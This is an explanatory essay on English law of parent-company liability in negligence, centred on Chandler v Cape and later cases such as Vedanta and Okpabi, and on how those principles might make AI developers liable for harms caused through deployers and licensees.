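# Parent-company liability under Chandler v Cape and the liability of AI developers for harms caused through subsidiaries and licensees

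## Why does it matter which company in a group caused the harm?

In the English law of negligence, each company is generally liable only for its own wrongs, so a parent company does not have to compensate people harmed by its subsidiary's business merely because it owns the subsidiary. In *Chandler v Cape plc* (2012), however, the Court of Appeal held a parent liable to a man who had contracted asbestosis while working for its subsidiary, because the parent had breached its own duty to him. That reasoning may matter for artificial intelligence (AI), where one company often trains a model and another, which may or may not belong to it, sells the product that causes the harm.

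Suppose a scaffolding company has two vans, a rented yard and very little money. One of its poles falls on a passer-by, who will never work again, and a court awards her £2 million. The company has let its insurance lapse. Lawyers would call it judgment-proof, meaning too poor or too thinly insured to pay the damages it owes. A large building group owns all of the company's shares, has drawn dividends from it for years and could easily pay the award. The passer-by may recover nothing unless she can make the group pay.

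### Separate companies, separate debts

Two rules stand in her way. Under separate legal personality, each company is its own legal person, with its own property, debts and liabilities. Under limited liability, shareholders who have paid for their shares need not put in more money when the company cannot pay its debts. The classic authority is the House of Lords' decision in *Salomon v. Salomon & Co Ltd* (1897).

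In 1892 Aron Salomon, a bootmaker in Whitechapel, sold his solvent business to a company he had formed with six members of his family. He came to hold 20,001 of its 20,007 shares. The company also gave him debentures, a form of secured loan, which put him ahead of its ordinary creditors if it failed. It soon failed after strikes and a slump in the boot trade, owing unsecured creditors £7,733. The trial judge thought the company was merely Salomon's agent, so he had to cover its debts. The appeal judges thought the scheme was contrary to the Companies Act 1862.

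The House of Lords rejected both views. Lord Halsbury reasoned that once a company validly exists, the law must treat it "like any other independent person", whatever its founders' motives. Lord Macnaghten added that even if the same people manage the business and take the profits as before, the company is not their agent or trustee.

The judges had limited sympathy for the creditors. Lord Herschell observed that nobody has to trust a limited company and that anyone can look up its capital first. That is a fair answer to a leather merchant who chose to supply boots on credit, but a poor one to the passer-by, who never chose to deal with the scaffolding company and had no chance to read its accounts or ask for a guarantee. The case before the Lords did not involve an injured stranger, but their rule binds her as much as the merchant.

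A company can own shares in other companies, and large businesses have made extensive use of this. *Lifting the veil*, a textbook chapter on company law, gives the example of a parent that owns all the shares in three other companies. The group is economically one business, but the law treats it as four separate persons. Claimants have often asked courts to disregard this separation, or "pierce the corporate veil", but they rarely succeed.

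The best-known failure was *Adams and Others v. Cape Industries Plc. and Another* (1990), a Court of Appeal case involving the same Cape group as *Chandler*. Cape, an English company, headed a group that mined asbestos in South Africa and marketed it in the United States through a wholly owned Illinois subsidiary. In a federal court in Texas, 206 claimants suing over asbestos exposure obtained a default judgment of more than $15 million after Cape declined to take part. All but one of them then tried to enforce it in England. To succeed on appeal, they had to show that Cape had been present in the United States. They argued that it was present through the Illinois subsidiary and, later, through the company that took over the subsidiary's work.

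The claimants first argued that the group was a single economic unit. The Court of Appeal accepted that the evidence gave this argument some support, and saw its appeal, but held that judges have no discretion to ignore the legal separation between parent and subsidiary. It also found that the subsidiary was not carrying on Cape's business as its agent, because it rented its own offices, employed its own staff, paid its own taxes and had no general authority to bind Cape to a contract.

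The remaining argument concerned the corporate veil. Cape had reorganised its American sales in 1978 partly to lower the risk that American courts would reach it. The court found nothing unlawful in this. The judges said that a group may arrange its affairs so that liability for its future activities falls on one member and not another, and called this right "inherent in our corporate law". But they were ruling on the enforcement of a foreign judgment, so they did not have to decide whether Cape itself had been careless towards the people who breathed the dust.

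Courts could still pierce the veil where a company was a mere façade, and in *Prest v Petrodel Resources Limited and others* (2013) the UK Supreme Court had to decide how far that exception went. Yasmin Prest wanted, as part of a divorce settlement, seven properties held in the names of companies her husband controlled. Lord Sumption thought that judges had used words such as "sham" to cover two different principles. Under the concealment principle, a court may look behind a company to find out who is really acting, which leaves the company's separate personality intact. Under the evasion principle, a court may disregard that personality, but only where someone already under a legal obligation or restriction deliberately uses a company to get around it. He gave the example of Horne, a managing director who had promised not to compete with his former employer and then formed a company to compete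 with it.

The building group has not done that, because it owed the passer-by no existing obligation that it could have evaded by forming the scaffolding company. Lord Sumption said it is no abuse to have a company, rather than its controller, incur a liability in the first place. His account carries less authority because Mrs Prest won on a different ground, that the companies held the properties on trust for her husband, and because, as Lord Clarke pointed out, counsel had never argued the distinction between concealment and evasion. Lawyers still generally treat it as the law, and it offers very little to most people whom a subsidiary injures.

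### What a claim in negligence requires

The passer-by can still sue the parent for its own wrongdoing. She would have to sue in the tort of negligence, the usual claim for unintended harm between people who have no contract.

She has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm her. She must then show breach, meaning that the defendant's conduct fell below the standard of a reasonable person in its position. She must also prove causation, which ordinarily means that the harm would not have happened but for the breach, and that no later event, such as somebody else's deliberate misuse, broke the causal link. Finally, she must have suffered a kind of damage for which the law gives compensation, which includes bodily injury. None of this should be hard to prove against the scaffolding company, but the first difficulty in a claim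 against the parent is showing that it owed her a duty.

For familiar relationships, such as driver and pedestrian or employer and employee, the courts settled the existence of a duty long ago. For new ones they have a three-stage test, which takes its name from *Caparo Industries plc v Dickman* (1990). Caparo had bought shares in an electrical manufacturer whose audited accounts made it look healthier than it was, and it sued the auditors. Under the test:

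- harm to the claimant must be a reasonably foreseeable result of the defendant's conduct;
- the relationship between claimant and defendant must have enough "proximity", which is a matter of how close and direct it is, and not only of physical distance;
- it must be fair, just and reasonable to impose the duty.

Caparo lost because the House of Lords held that the law requires company audits to help shareholders supervise the company, not to help investors decide what to buy. The auditors therefore owed Caparo no duty as a buyer of shares, and foreseeability alone was not enough to create one. Proximity remains the least clear part of the test, and some judges and scholars doubt that it adds much to the conclusion that a duty exists. In *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2018), the Supreme Court warned judges not to apply the three stages in every case. They should first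 look to established categories of duty and develop the law by analogy with them, considering fairness only in new situations.

In general, nobody has a legal duty to stop a third party from doing harm. A stranger who notices that scaffolders have left a pole loose and says nothing commits no tort, even if the danger is obvious. The rule applies within corporate groups because a subsidiary is a separate legal person, and so counts as a third party in relation to its parent.

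The rule has exceptions, which *Robinson* lists. A person may have to protect someone from a danger that another has created if the person has assumed responsibility for that protection, has done something that prevents others from giving it, has special control over the source of the danger, or has a status that creates the duty. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co* (1970), young offenders on a training exercise slipped away from the officers in charge of them and damaged a yacht. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could owe the yacht's owners a duty because the boys were in its officers' custody and under their control.

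Causing harm can be hard to distinguish from failing to prevent it. In *Robinson*, police officers knocked over an elderly pedestrian while arresting a suspected drug dealer in the street. The Supreme Court treated this as harm the officers had caused by their own actions, so the claimant did not need an exception to the general rule against liability for failing to prevent harm.

### Three ways to make a parent pay

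Veil-piercing, vicarious liability and a direct duty of care can all make a parent company liable for damages, which is one reason people confuse them. But they rest on different wrongs, and a claimant has to prove different things for each.

When a court pierces the corporate veil, it disregards the subsidiary's separate legal personality and makes the parent answer for the subsidiary's liability. The claimant must prove the abuse of the company that Lord Sumption described, but need not prove that the parent was careless towards the victim.

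Vicarious liability makes one person liable for another's wrong because of their relationship, though the two remain separate legal persons. The standard case is an employer's liability for an employee's negligence at work. If a fitter forgets to tighten a clamp, the scaffolding company that employs him is liable, even if it trained and supervised him perfectly. But owning shares in the scaffolding company does not make the building group the fitter's employer, and ownership alone does not make the group vicariously liable for the company's wrongs either.

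A direct duty depends on the parent's own conduct. Suppose the group's safety engineers wrote the scaffolders' instructions and specified the wrong clamp. The passer-by could claim that the group itself had been careless, and she would have to prove duty, breach, causation and damage against it. If she succeeded, the scaffolding company would normally remain liable too. The court would not need to disregard any company's separate personality. As the UK Supreme Court recognised in *Prest*, a company's controller may be personally liable for its own part in events without the court piercing the veil. *Salomon* and *Adams* therefore do not rule out a claim under *Chandler*, which concerns a direct duty.

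### The companies behind an AI product

With AI, the company that does the harm may be a small software business. For example, it might sell an app that gives people advice about their medicines and runs on a much larger company's language model. The app might then recommend a dangerous dose to a customer.

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe the supply chain behind such products. The developer is the company that trains the model and, in most cases, decides how to release it. One or more deployers, the businesses that use the model in a product or service, often adapt it first. The user, such as the customer with the medicines app, gets output from the product. Sometimes there is also a recipient, such as the passer-by under the scaffolding, who feels the effects without having had any part in producing them. The European Union's AI Act,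 however, calls the developer of an AI system its "provider", and by "deployer" it means roughly what Reed and colleagues mean by a user.

Contracts create further roles. A licensee is a separate business that has a developer's permission to use or build on its model. Some licensees run a copy of the model on their own machines. An API reseller is a licensee that resells access to a model that stays on the developer's or a cloud company's servers. (An API, or application programming interface, is the connection through which one company's software sends requests to another's.) A company can fill several of these roles, and a deployer may be the developer's own subsidiary. Perhaps more often, the two are not linked by shareholding, so there is no veil between parent and subsidiary to pierce.

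The customer has reason to look past the app company, both because it may be as judgment-proof as the scaffolders and because the developer knows more about the model. Reed and colleagues note that deployers are often smaller and less technically capable than developers, who better understand their models' limitations and how they fail. If the dangerous advice came from a fault in the model, the app company may have been unable to find or repair it. But Reed and colleagues also note, in the developer's defence, that it does not know how others will actually use its model, and that the deployer brings the model into the setting where the harm occurs. How much control developers keep over deployers is a question of fact that varies with the contract and the technology.

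In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a legal statement on liability for AI harms. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* describes the taskforce as an industry-led body that promotes the use of English law for technology. Leading technology barristers wrote the statement, which carries weight as expert opinion but does not bind courts. Its main conclusion, according to Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026), is that the existing common law is flexible enough to deal with AI harms. The outcome of a given claim can still be hard to predict. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* stresses that duties will depend heavily on the facts at each point in the supply chain. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* adds that negligence will often decide who bears a loss that no contract allocates.

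Vicarious liability fits poorly because an AI model is not a legal person in English law, so it cannot commit a tort for which its developer would be liable as an employer would be. The customer would have to identify a person or company that committed a tort, then show that its relationship with the developer was close enough to make the developer liable for it.

A direct claim against the developer can raise a difficulty that the pedestrian in *Robinson* did not face. If the developer trained and carelessly released a model that gives dangerous advice about medicines, the customer can say that the developer's own act injured her. If the model was sound but the app company removed its warnings, her complaint is that the developer failed to stop the app company, and she will need one of the exceptions.

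## What did the court decide in Chandler v Cape?

David Chandler needed one of those exceptions. He was 18 when he started loading bricks at a works in Uxbridge, west of London, in April 1959. He worked there until that October, and again from January 1961 to February 1962. Another part of the site made Asbestolux, a fireproof asbestos board, in a factory with no sides, and the dust drifted into the yard where he worked. In 2007 he learned that he had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs.

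Chandler's employer, Cape Building Products Ltd ("Cape Products"), had plainly been negligent, but it had been dissolved. A claimant can sometimes have a dissolved company revived to reach its insurer, but that would not have helped Chandler. The company's policy excluded pneumoconiosis, a family of lung diseases caused by dust, and a judge had already ruled in another case that this exclusion covered asbestosis. Chandler therefore sued the parent, Cape plc, arguing that both companies had wronged him and that each was liable for his whole loss.

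In *Chandler v Cape PLC* (2011), the trial judge, Wyn Williams, had to decide only whether Cape had owed Chandler a duty of care. The parties agreed damages of £120,000 before the trial ended, and Cape accepted that if it had owed the duty, it had breached it. Wyn Williams held that Cape had owed the duty. The Court of Appeal unanimously dismissed Cape's appeal in *Chandler v Cape plc* (2012), where Lady Justice Arden gave the only reasoned judgment. Because of Cape's concession, neither court had to work out in detail what a reasonably careful parent company would have done about the dust.

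### Cape's part in the Uxbridge factory

Cape had made asbestos products at Barking since before the First World War. By 1945 it needed more space, so it bought a majority of the shares in a brick company at Uxbridge that had an empty factory on its land. Cape installed its own machinery there and ran the asbestos business itself, paying rent to the subsidiary. In 1956 it sold that business to the brick company, which took on the asbestos workers and changed its name to Cape Building Products. Cape soon owned all of the subsidiary's shares.

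Cape had therefore set up the open-sided factory, although it sold the business almost three years before Chandler arrived. This history helped Chandler a good deal, because a parent that buys an existing business and leaves it alone has done much less to create the danger.

Cape Products was nevertheless a real company with its own business. It owned its assets and handled its own sales, and its directors made many decisions, some important, without consulting Cape. Chandler's lawyers did not allege that it was a sham, and both sides agreed that there was no ground for piercing the corporate veil.

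### What the judges knew about the parent

The evidence was thin after half a century. The people who had managed Cape Products were dead. The only witness to testify in person was Kevin Browne, an 89-year-old doctor who had first worked at the factory in 1974. The judges otherwise relied on board minutes, a few letters and statements from earlier lawsuits.

Wyn Williams found that throughout Chandler's employment Cape had a group medical adviser responsible for the health of workers in all its companies. Part of the evidence was an October 1961 letter in which a Dr Smither asked a government factory inspector what the regulations required when a man had asbestosis. The two had spent a day at Uxbridge discussing a worker with the disease.

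Cape's barrister, Jeremy Stuart-Smith QC, called these letters "slim pickings". He argued that Smither was pursuing his own research, and pointed to a staff record that dated his appointment as group medical adviser to 1963, after Chandler had left. Arden replied that if the record were right, Cape would inexplicably have had no group medical adviser for about six years. She also thought Smither would hardly have used Cape's notepaper unless he was representing Cape. In her view his exact title did not matter much, because he was researching the link between asbestos and disease for Cape's benefit and must have known of the risks for at least part of the time Chandler was breathing the dust.

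Cape also had a chief chemist, Dr Gaze, who looked for ways to suppress dust. Wyn Williams thought it inconceivable that Gaze did this only for the factories Cape ran directly.

Other evidence concerned the ordinary running of the business. Cape Products could not make capital investments without its parent's approval. In 1959 Cape's directors considered a £237,000 scheme to expand Asbestolux production, including £157,000 at Uxbridge. In 1961 they agreed in principle to spend about £700,000 to double the number of machines there. Cape Products made Asbestolux to Cape's specification, and that year it added a different asbestos fibre to the mix "in accordance with agreed group policy".

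Finally, Wyn Williams found no sign that working practices had changed since Cape ran the factory. The subsidiary had inherited its method of making Asbestolux from Cape, so Cape knew how the work was done. He called the escape of dust a "systemic failure" rather than a lapse in day-to-day management, and found that Cape was fully aware of it. Cape did not appeal against that finding.

Some evidence suggested that Cape did not control health and safety at the factory. The factory had its own doctor and safety committee, and Jock Sim, who had joined Cape's personnel department in 1966, had stated in another case that health and safety was never centrally controlled. But Sim had also described detailed instructions from Cape on working safely with asbestos, which were already in place when he arrived. Wyn Williams inferred that these instructions applied to the subsidiaries too, and he did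 not think that a local committee relieved Cape of all responsibility.

Cape's lawyers argued that the judge had reversed the burden of proof. The judge had noted that the group had a written health and safety policy in the 1970s, and that Cape had offered no evidence that it lacked one earlier. Arden saw no error, because Chandler had produced enough evidence for a court to infer an earlier policy unless Cape could show otherwise. The inference was fairly generous to Chandler, and a parent with fuller records might have rebutted it.

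### Why the parent owed a duty

Arden began with the general rule that nobody has to prevent a third party from causing harm. She then considered the exception for assumption of responsibility, which applies when the law treats a company's conduct as taking on a duty to protect someone. She compared Cape to the Home Office in *Dorset Yacht*, which had control over the young offenders, and to independent contractors, who can owe a duty to the employees of the business that hires them.

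Arden said that whether a company has assumed responsibility is a question of law, and that a court need not find it did so voluntarily. She considered the phrase "assumption of responsibility" misleading because it suggests a voluntary act, and she suggested that "attachment" of responsibility might be more accurate. A parent may therefore acquire the duty through what it does and knows, without having agreed to protect its subsidiary's workers.

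Cape proposed two limits on the duty, and the Court of Appeal rejected both. Under the first, a parent would owe a duty only if it had absolute control of the subsidiary. Arden found no support for this in the earlier cases. She added that a parent may be responsible for only part of its subsidiary's safety arrangements, such as high-level advice or strategy, while the subsidiary remains responsible for the rest.

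Cape also argued that judges should ignore the "normal incidents" of the relationship between parent and subsidiary. Stuart-Smith's examples included shared directors, approval of capital spending, a common bank and production of the same goods. This test would have removed much of Chandler's evidence. Arden replied that no earlier case supported it, and that groups operate so differently that a court cannot always say what is normal. Some parents, for example, run a subsidiary as if it were a department.

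Arden LJ asked whether Cape's own conduct amounted to taking on a direct duty to its subsidiary's employees. In her view, a parent does not take on responsibility "by reason only" that it owns another company, and she emphatically denied that the case involved piercing the corporate veil. Ordinary dealings within a group can help to show whether a parent has taken on such a duty, but the claimant must still connect them to the danger that injured him.

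In Chandler's case the connection was close. Arden reasoned that when Cape set up an asbestos business beside a brickworks, it must have implicitly undertaken to run it without endangering the brick workers. After the sale, Cape kept some control over production. It knew that dust was escaping, knew more about asbestos than Cape Products did, and had far greater resources. She concluded that Cape had a duty either to advise Cape Products on how to give the brick workers a safe system of work, or to ensure that it did so.

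Arden did not choose between these two versions of the duty because a breach of either would have caused Chandler's injury. Cape had given Cape Products instructions on other matters and, as far as anyone knew, Cape Products had obeyed, which suggested it would have followed safety advice too. In a different case the choice could decide the outcome. A parent with a duty only to advise could meet it by sending a clear and competent warning, even if the subsidiary ignored it, whereas a parent with a duty to ensure safety would have to check what the subsidiary did and perhaps force it to act.

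Stuart-Smith objected that no evidence showed Cape had dictated safety policy at Uxbridge, and that nobody had criticised any particular advice from Smither. This did not surprise Arden, because Chandler's complaint was that Cape had failed to give advice or take precautions at all. She accepted that Cape was not responsible for carrying out safety measures at the factory. Chandler might have had a much harder case if he had fallen ill because the subsidiary let an extractor fan break down. But a working fan could hardly have contained the dust, because the factory building had no walls.

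The court also held that the later dissolution of Cape Products had no bearing on whether Cape owed a duty. Judges must look at the position when the parent is said to have taken on responsibility, and in 1959 nobody knew whether Cape Products would be able to pay damages in 2011. A subsidiary's inability to pay damages therefore does not help a victim prove that the parent owed a duty. By the same reasoning, a parent that owes a duty does not escape it because its subsidiary is solvent. Arden accepted that the parent's liability would be joint and several even if its role had been only advisory, so the victim could recover the full sum from either company.

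### The four indicators

In paragraph 80 of the judgment, Arden summarised the circumstances in which the law may make a parent responsible for the health and safety of its subsidiary's employees. Lawyers often call them the *Chandler* indicators. They include a situation where:

1. the businesses of the parent and the subsidiary are the same in a relevant respect;
2. the parent knows more, or ought to know more, about some relevant aspect of health and safety in the industry;
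3. the subsidiary's system of work is unsafe, and the parent knew this or ought to have known it;
4. the subsidiary or its workers would look to the parent to protect them with that greater knowledge, and the parent knew this or should have foreseen it.

Arden wrote that the relevant circumstances "include" this situation, so a claimant who cannot prove all four points does not automatically lose. The UK Supreme Court later confirmed in *Vedanta* and *Okpabi* that the four points are not a separate legal test.

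What a parent ought to have known or foreseen can satisfy each of the last three indicators, so a parent cannot be sure of escaping liability by avoiding information about its subsidiary. The court did not need this part of the rule to find Cape liable, because Cape actually knew about the dust.

Arden said that a claimant can satisfy the fourth indicator, reliance, without showing that the parent habitually intervened in the subsidiary's safety policies. A court may look at the whole relationship and find the necessary reliance where the parent regularly intervened in trading matters such as production and funding. Chandler did not have to show that he personally relied on Cape's doctors or had even heard of them.

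This inference makes some sense, since a factory manager who takes instructions from head office about fibres and machines might well expect head office to warn him that the fibres are deadly. At Uxbridge the danger came from the production process that Cape had designed, so control over production clearly affected safety. The inference is weaker if the parent only approves budgets. An accountant who refuses to pay for a new machine may know nothing about lung disease, and the subsidiary has little reason to think otherwise. Arden said only that a court "may" infer reliance from this kind of intervention, so judges can distinguish between controlling production and approving budgets.

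The indicators also refer to employees and systems of work, because Chandler was an employee. The court did not have to decide whether a parent could owe a similar duty to its subsidiary's customers or neighbours.

### The licence to Nippon Asbestos

The evidence showed that in June 1961 the directors of Cape Products discussed a visit from Nippon Asbestos, a Japanese company outside the group, and a possible licence for it to make and sell Asbestolux. They agreed that any final agreement should go through the group's company secretary and that any licensing arrangement would need the approval of Cape's board.

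The Court of Appeal used this only as evidence that Cape Products had become part of an integrated group. Arden inferred that its directors were considering the whole group's interests as well as their own company's. Stuart-Smith replied that a parent would naturally take an interest in licensing know-how, and that this was no evidence of who was responsible for workers' health.

Nippon's employees might have faced the same dust if they made the same board, but none of them was a claimant. Neither court considered whether Cape or its subsidiary owed them a duty, or what safety information the licence would have required either company to supply. *Chandler* therefore leaves open whether a licensor owes a duty to people harmed by its licensee's business.

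### Earlier claims against parents

Chandler's lawyers could build on some earlier cases, but in none of those Arden cited had an English court held a parent liable to a subsidiary's employee after a trial. In *Connelly v RTZ Corporation plc*, a man who had worked at a Namibian uranium mine developed cancer of the larynx and sued the mining company's English parent. He alleged that the parent had devised the mine's health and safety policy and that it or an English subsidiary had implemented it. The defendants asked the High Court to throw out the claim.

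In 1998 Mr Justice Wright held that these allegations, if true, could give rise to a duty. He compared the parent to an outside consultant who advises an employer on safety and can foresee that bad advice will injure the workers. He thought such a situation would be "an unusual one". Connelly's claim still failed because he had started it too late. In *Ngcobo v Thor Chemicals Holdings Ltd* (1995), another High Court judge had also accepted that a parent arguably owed a duty to its subsidiary's employees.

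Cape was also the defendant in *Lubbe v Cape plc* (2000), which concerned some 3,000 claims over asbestos in South Africa. The House of Lords decided only that the claims could go ahead in England, because the claimants were unlikely to find lawyers or funding in South Africa. But Lord Bingham described what a trial would have to investigate, including Cape's part in controlling the group's operations, what its directors and employees knew, and what they did or failed to do. A decade later, in *Chandler*, Wyn Williams examined much the same matters using similar kinds of documents.

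Chandler's lawyers, Robert Weir and Vijay Ganapathy, wrote in *In the line of duty* (New Law Journal, 2012) that no parent had previously been found liable in negligence to a subsidiary's employee. That is wrong if cases outside England count, because the New South Wales Court of Appeal had held a parent liable to a man who had worked for its asbestos subsidiary in *CSR Ltd v Wren* (1997). Arden's judgment does not mention *Wren*, which would not have bound her but was a closer precedent than any of the English cases she cited.

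### How lawyers and scholars reacted

Commentators disagreed about how new the ruling was. Patten, in *Target practice*, wrote after the High Court judgment that employers' liability is part of the wider law of negligence. On that view, it is unremarkable that somebody other than the employer can owe a worker a duty. Clifford Chance's *Chandler v Cape* (2012), a law firm's briefing for companies, described the decision as a "new and potentially easier route" for claims against parents. The firm noted that courts rarely pierce the corporate veil in practice, and suggested that under *Chandler* even the subsidiary might be able to sue.

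One solicitor, Eccles, argued that the court had in effect pierced the corporate veil, though it used the existing concept of assumption of responsibility to do so. In the case comment *United Kingdom*, Gibbs (2013) replied that the judges had enforced Cape's own obligation and so had respected the separateness of the two companies. Gibbs also concluded that they had not changed the overall position on parent liability.

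Gibbs is right about the veil, but the second conclusion is harder to accept. The principle was old, but the court applied it to a new relationship and allowed claimants to rely on evidence about production and funding that Cape wanted excluded. This became more important a year later, when *Prest* left very little room for veil-piercing. Day observes in *Negligence and the Corporate Veil* that claimants then had to rely more on ordinary principles of private law.

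Weir and Ganapathy expected the duty to spread beyond asbestos and thought it might extend to people who were not employees. They had just won the case and had an interest in reading it broadly, but nothing in Arden's reasoning ruled this out. In 2016 a High Court judge in the *Vedanta* litigation approvingly cited Sanger's *Crossing the Corporate Veil* (2012), a *Cambridge Law Journal* note on the decision.

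The decision may also give parents an incentive to stay out of their subsidiaries' affairs, which could make workers less safe. Turner argues in *Revisiting the Direct Liability of Parent Entities Following Chandler v Cape Plc* that Arden's approach to knowledge and control increases the risk that parents will be liable, and that they should be cautious about controlling their subsidiaries. If Cape had never sent Smither to Uxbridge or employed a chemist to study dust, Chandler would have had less evidence against it, and the factory would have been no safer. The references to what a parent "ought to have known" only reduce this problem, because people have little reason to rely on a parent that stays well away from its subsidiary.

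Petrin and Choudhury (2019) favour a different rule, modelled on vicarious liability. They suggest that courts could ask whether one company furthers the economic goals of another company or group, is functionally part of its business, or serves to shift liability away from it. Courts would also need an equivalent of the requirement that an employee's wrong be committed in the course of employment. Under such a rule, a parent would gain much less by keeping its doctors out of its subsidiaries. The rule would also change the law much more than *Chandler* did, because Wyn Williams had held Cape liable for its own breach of duty, without relying on vicarious liability or any theory that treats a corporate group as one enterprise.

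## How have later courts changed the test for a parent's duty?

Two years after *Chandler*, the Court of Appeal rejected another asbestos claim against a parent company. The claimant, David Thompson, had started as a labourer at a haulage company's warehouse in Salford in 1969. He and his colleagues unloaded raw asbestos by hand, sometimes for days at a time, from containers that came from Manchester docks. He understood that the dockers there refused to handle it. By the time of the appeal he was 60 and had a disabling thickening of the membrane around his lungs.

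Neither of the subsidiaries that had employed Thompson could pay damages, and apparently neither had insurance that would cover his claim, so he sued their parent, The Renwick Group plc. After a one-day hearing of evidence on the duty of care alone, a county court judge decided in his favour. Robert Weir QC, one of the lawyers who had won *Chandler* for the worker, represented the parent on appeal. In *David Thompson and The Renwick Group plc*, Lord Justice Tomlinson (2014) held that the parent had owed no duty, and the other two judges agreed.

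### A parent that only held shares

The county court judge had relied on the role of Mr Rushton, who came from what Thompson called Renwick's headquarters in Exeter and gradually took over the depot. Rushton became a director of the subsidiary, and the parent had probably nominated him. Tomlinson held that this could not create a duty, because a director who runs a company acts on behalf of that company, whoever chose him. A parent therefore does not take on responsibility for workers' safety merely by appointing a director to oversee safety.

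Thompson's barrister then argued that the evidence as a whole showed a close enough relationship. Thompson had driven a lorry in Renwick livery, the delivery notes carried the Renwick name, and the subsidiaries shared depots and loads. When a dock strike stranded him in Southampton, someone in Exeter arranged a taxi home. Tomlinson pointed out that another subsidiary, Renwick Haulage, operated from Exeter and could have been behind the taxi and the livery. At most, the evidence showed several subsidiaries working together as one division of a group.

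There was also no evidence that the parent had ever done anything except hold shares in other companies, let alone handle asbestos. Tomlinson insisted that this was "no mere formalism". In his view, the *Chandler* indicators describe a parent that is better placed than its subsidiary to protect the workers because it knows more, so it is fair to infer that the subsidiary will rely on it. Thompson's barrister objected that nobody in the mid-1970s needed much expertise to see the danger of moving raw asbestos by hand. Tomlinson thought this very probably true, but it did not show that the parent knew more than the subsidiary. A slightly perverse consequence is that a parent's superior knowledge becomes harder to show as the danger becomes more obvious.

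Day observes that the basic story in *Chandler* and *Renwick* is similar. But Chandler had Cape's board minutes and its doctor's letters, whereas no relevant Renwick documents had survived. Thompson, the claimant in *Renwick*, may have lost because the parent company was passive or because nobody could prove otherwise.

### Taking over or giving advice

The next important claims came from people harmed abroad, and they reached the appeal courts before any trial. The claimants sued an English parent, known as the anchor defendant, in England and then sought permission to add its foreign subsidiary as a "necessary or proper party". If the claim against the parent has no real prospect of success, the claimants cannot use it to bring the subsidiary before an English court. A parent therefore has good reason to contest the duty of care at the outset. The court then rules on jurisdiction, deciding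 whether the claim is arguable enough to be heard and leaving liability for trial.

In *AAA v Unilever plc* (2018), the claimants had worked or lived on a Kenyan tea plantation that armed mobs attacked after the disputed 2007 election. They argued that Unilever should have done more to make its Kenyan subsidiary prepare for such violence. The Court of Appeal held that they had no arguable case against the parent, because the subsidiary had handled its own crisis planning without relevant advice from Unilever.

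In that case, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *UK Supreme Court clarifies issues on parent company liability*, Lord Justice Sales thought that situations in which a parent might owe a duty to outsiders would usually fall into two basic types. Either the parent has effectively taken over the management of the subsidiary's activity, or it has advised the subsidiary on how to manage a particular risk. He also said that tort law has no special doctrine for parent companies. The two types usefully summarise what a claimant would look for, but a parent might write safety rules for a whole group without running a subsidiary's operations or advising it about a particular risk.

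### From workers to neighbours

The UK Supreme Court's *Vedanta Resources PLC and another (Appellants) v Lungowe and others (Respondents)* (2019) concerned the Nchanga copper mine in Zambia. About 1,826 villagers, most of them very poor farmers, alleged that since 2005 toxic waste from the mine had polluted the water they drank and used on their crops. A Zambian company, Konkola Copper Mines (KCM), owned and ran the mine. KCM's ultimate parent was Vedanta, incorporated in the UK.

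Vedanta argued that the claim depended on a new and controversial kind of liability. Lord Briggs, with whom the other four judges agreed, replied that parent companies' liability for their subsidiaries' activities is not a distinct category of negligence, so ordinary principles apply. Whether the parent owes a duty depends on how far, and in what way, it used its opportunity to "take over, intervene in, control, supervise or advise the management" of the subsidiary's relevant operations.

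Lord Briggs also declined to confine the cases to Sales's two types. He saw no limit to the ways a group might organise itself. At one extreme, a parent passively invests in separate businesses. At the other, it reorganises them so thoroughly that they operate as a single undertaking and the boundaries between the companies no longer matter to the managers.

The villagers, unlike Mr Chandler, had never worked for the subsidiary. Lord Briggs saw no difficulty in this, and said the result in *Chandler* would surely have been the same if the asbestos dust had blown onto neighbouring land. A parent's duty can therefore extend to people outside the business. Any argument about AI depends on this, because the customer with the medicines app works for neither the developer nor the app company.

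The villagers' best evidence was Vedanta's own published statements about its oversight of its subsidiaries. One said that it had the same ultimate control over KCM as over a wholly owned subsidiary, although the Zambian government held a significant minority stake. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Confirms Zambia Environmental Group Claims Can Proceed Against Parent Company* (2019) reports that Lord Briggs considered the published materials enough on their own to make the case arguable. He was less impressed by the witness evidence and a services agreement between the companies. A commentary by the law firm Freshfields, *Lungowe v Vedanta sustainability policies and the duty of care*, therefore drew attention to the risks in how companies write their sustainability policies.

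The villagers nearly lost on the question of where the case should be heard. Zambia would have been the proper place, and Vedanta had offered to be sued there. But the villagers were too poor to pay lawyers, could not get legal aid and could not use "no win, no fee" agreements, which Zambian law prohibits. Too few Zambian legal teams had the experience and resources for a case of that size. The court let the claim against KCM stay in England because there was a real risk that the villagers would not obtain substantial justice in Zambia.

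Small's *Duty of care* summarises the Vedanta decision as holding that English parent companies can be sued in England for torts their subsidiaries allegedly committed overseas. This is slightly imprecise, because the claim against Vedanta depended on the parent's own conduct.

### Why control is only a starting point

In the UK Supreme Court case *Okpabi and others v Royal Dutch Shell plc and another* (2021), two Nigerian communities, Ogale and Bille, sued over oil that had leaked from pipelines in the Niger Delta. About 40,000 people lived in Ogale, and 2,335 people from Bille brought a separate claim. The defendants were Royal Dutch Shell, then the parent of the Shell group, and its Nigerian subsidiary, the Shell Petroleum Development Company of Nigeria (SPDC). SPDC operated the pipelines for a joint venture in which it held 30 per cent and Nigeria's state oil company held 55 per cent.

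The High Court and a majority of the Court of Appeal had found no arguable case against the parent. Lord Justice Simon distinguished between a parent that controls an operation and one that issues mandatory standards to a whole group. He thought the claimants' evidence "proved too much", because Shell applied the same standards to all its companies. If the standards created a duty in Nigeria, the parent might owe one to people near the group's operations worldwide. Sir Geoffrey Vos added that a parent would hardly set up a network of foreign subsidiaries, each with its own managers, if it meant to be responsible for all their operations.

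Sales dissented, asking why the parent of a large group should escape a duty that the parent of one subsidiary would owe on the same facts. This is a good answer to the concern about the number of subsidiaries, provided the claimants can show that the parent was involved in the operation that harmed them. A serious mistake in a group-wide standard can affect every country where the standard applies.

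The Supreme Court unanimously allowed the appeal. Lord Hamblen generally preferred Sales's analysis and identified several errors in the majority's approach. In his view, judges should make no general assumption that a group's corporate structure counts against a duty. Issuing group-wide policies can also be enough, in some cases, for a parent to owe a duty.

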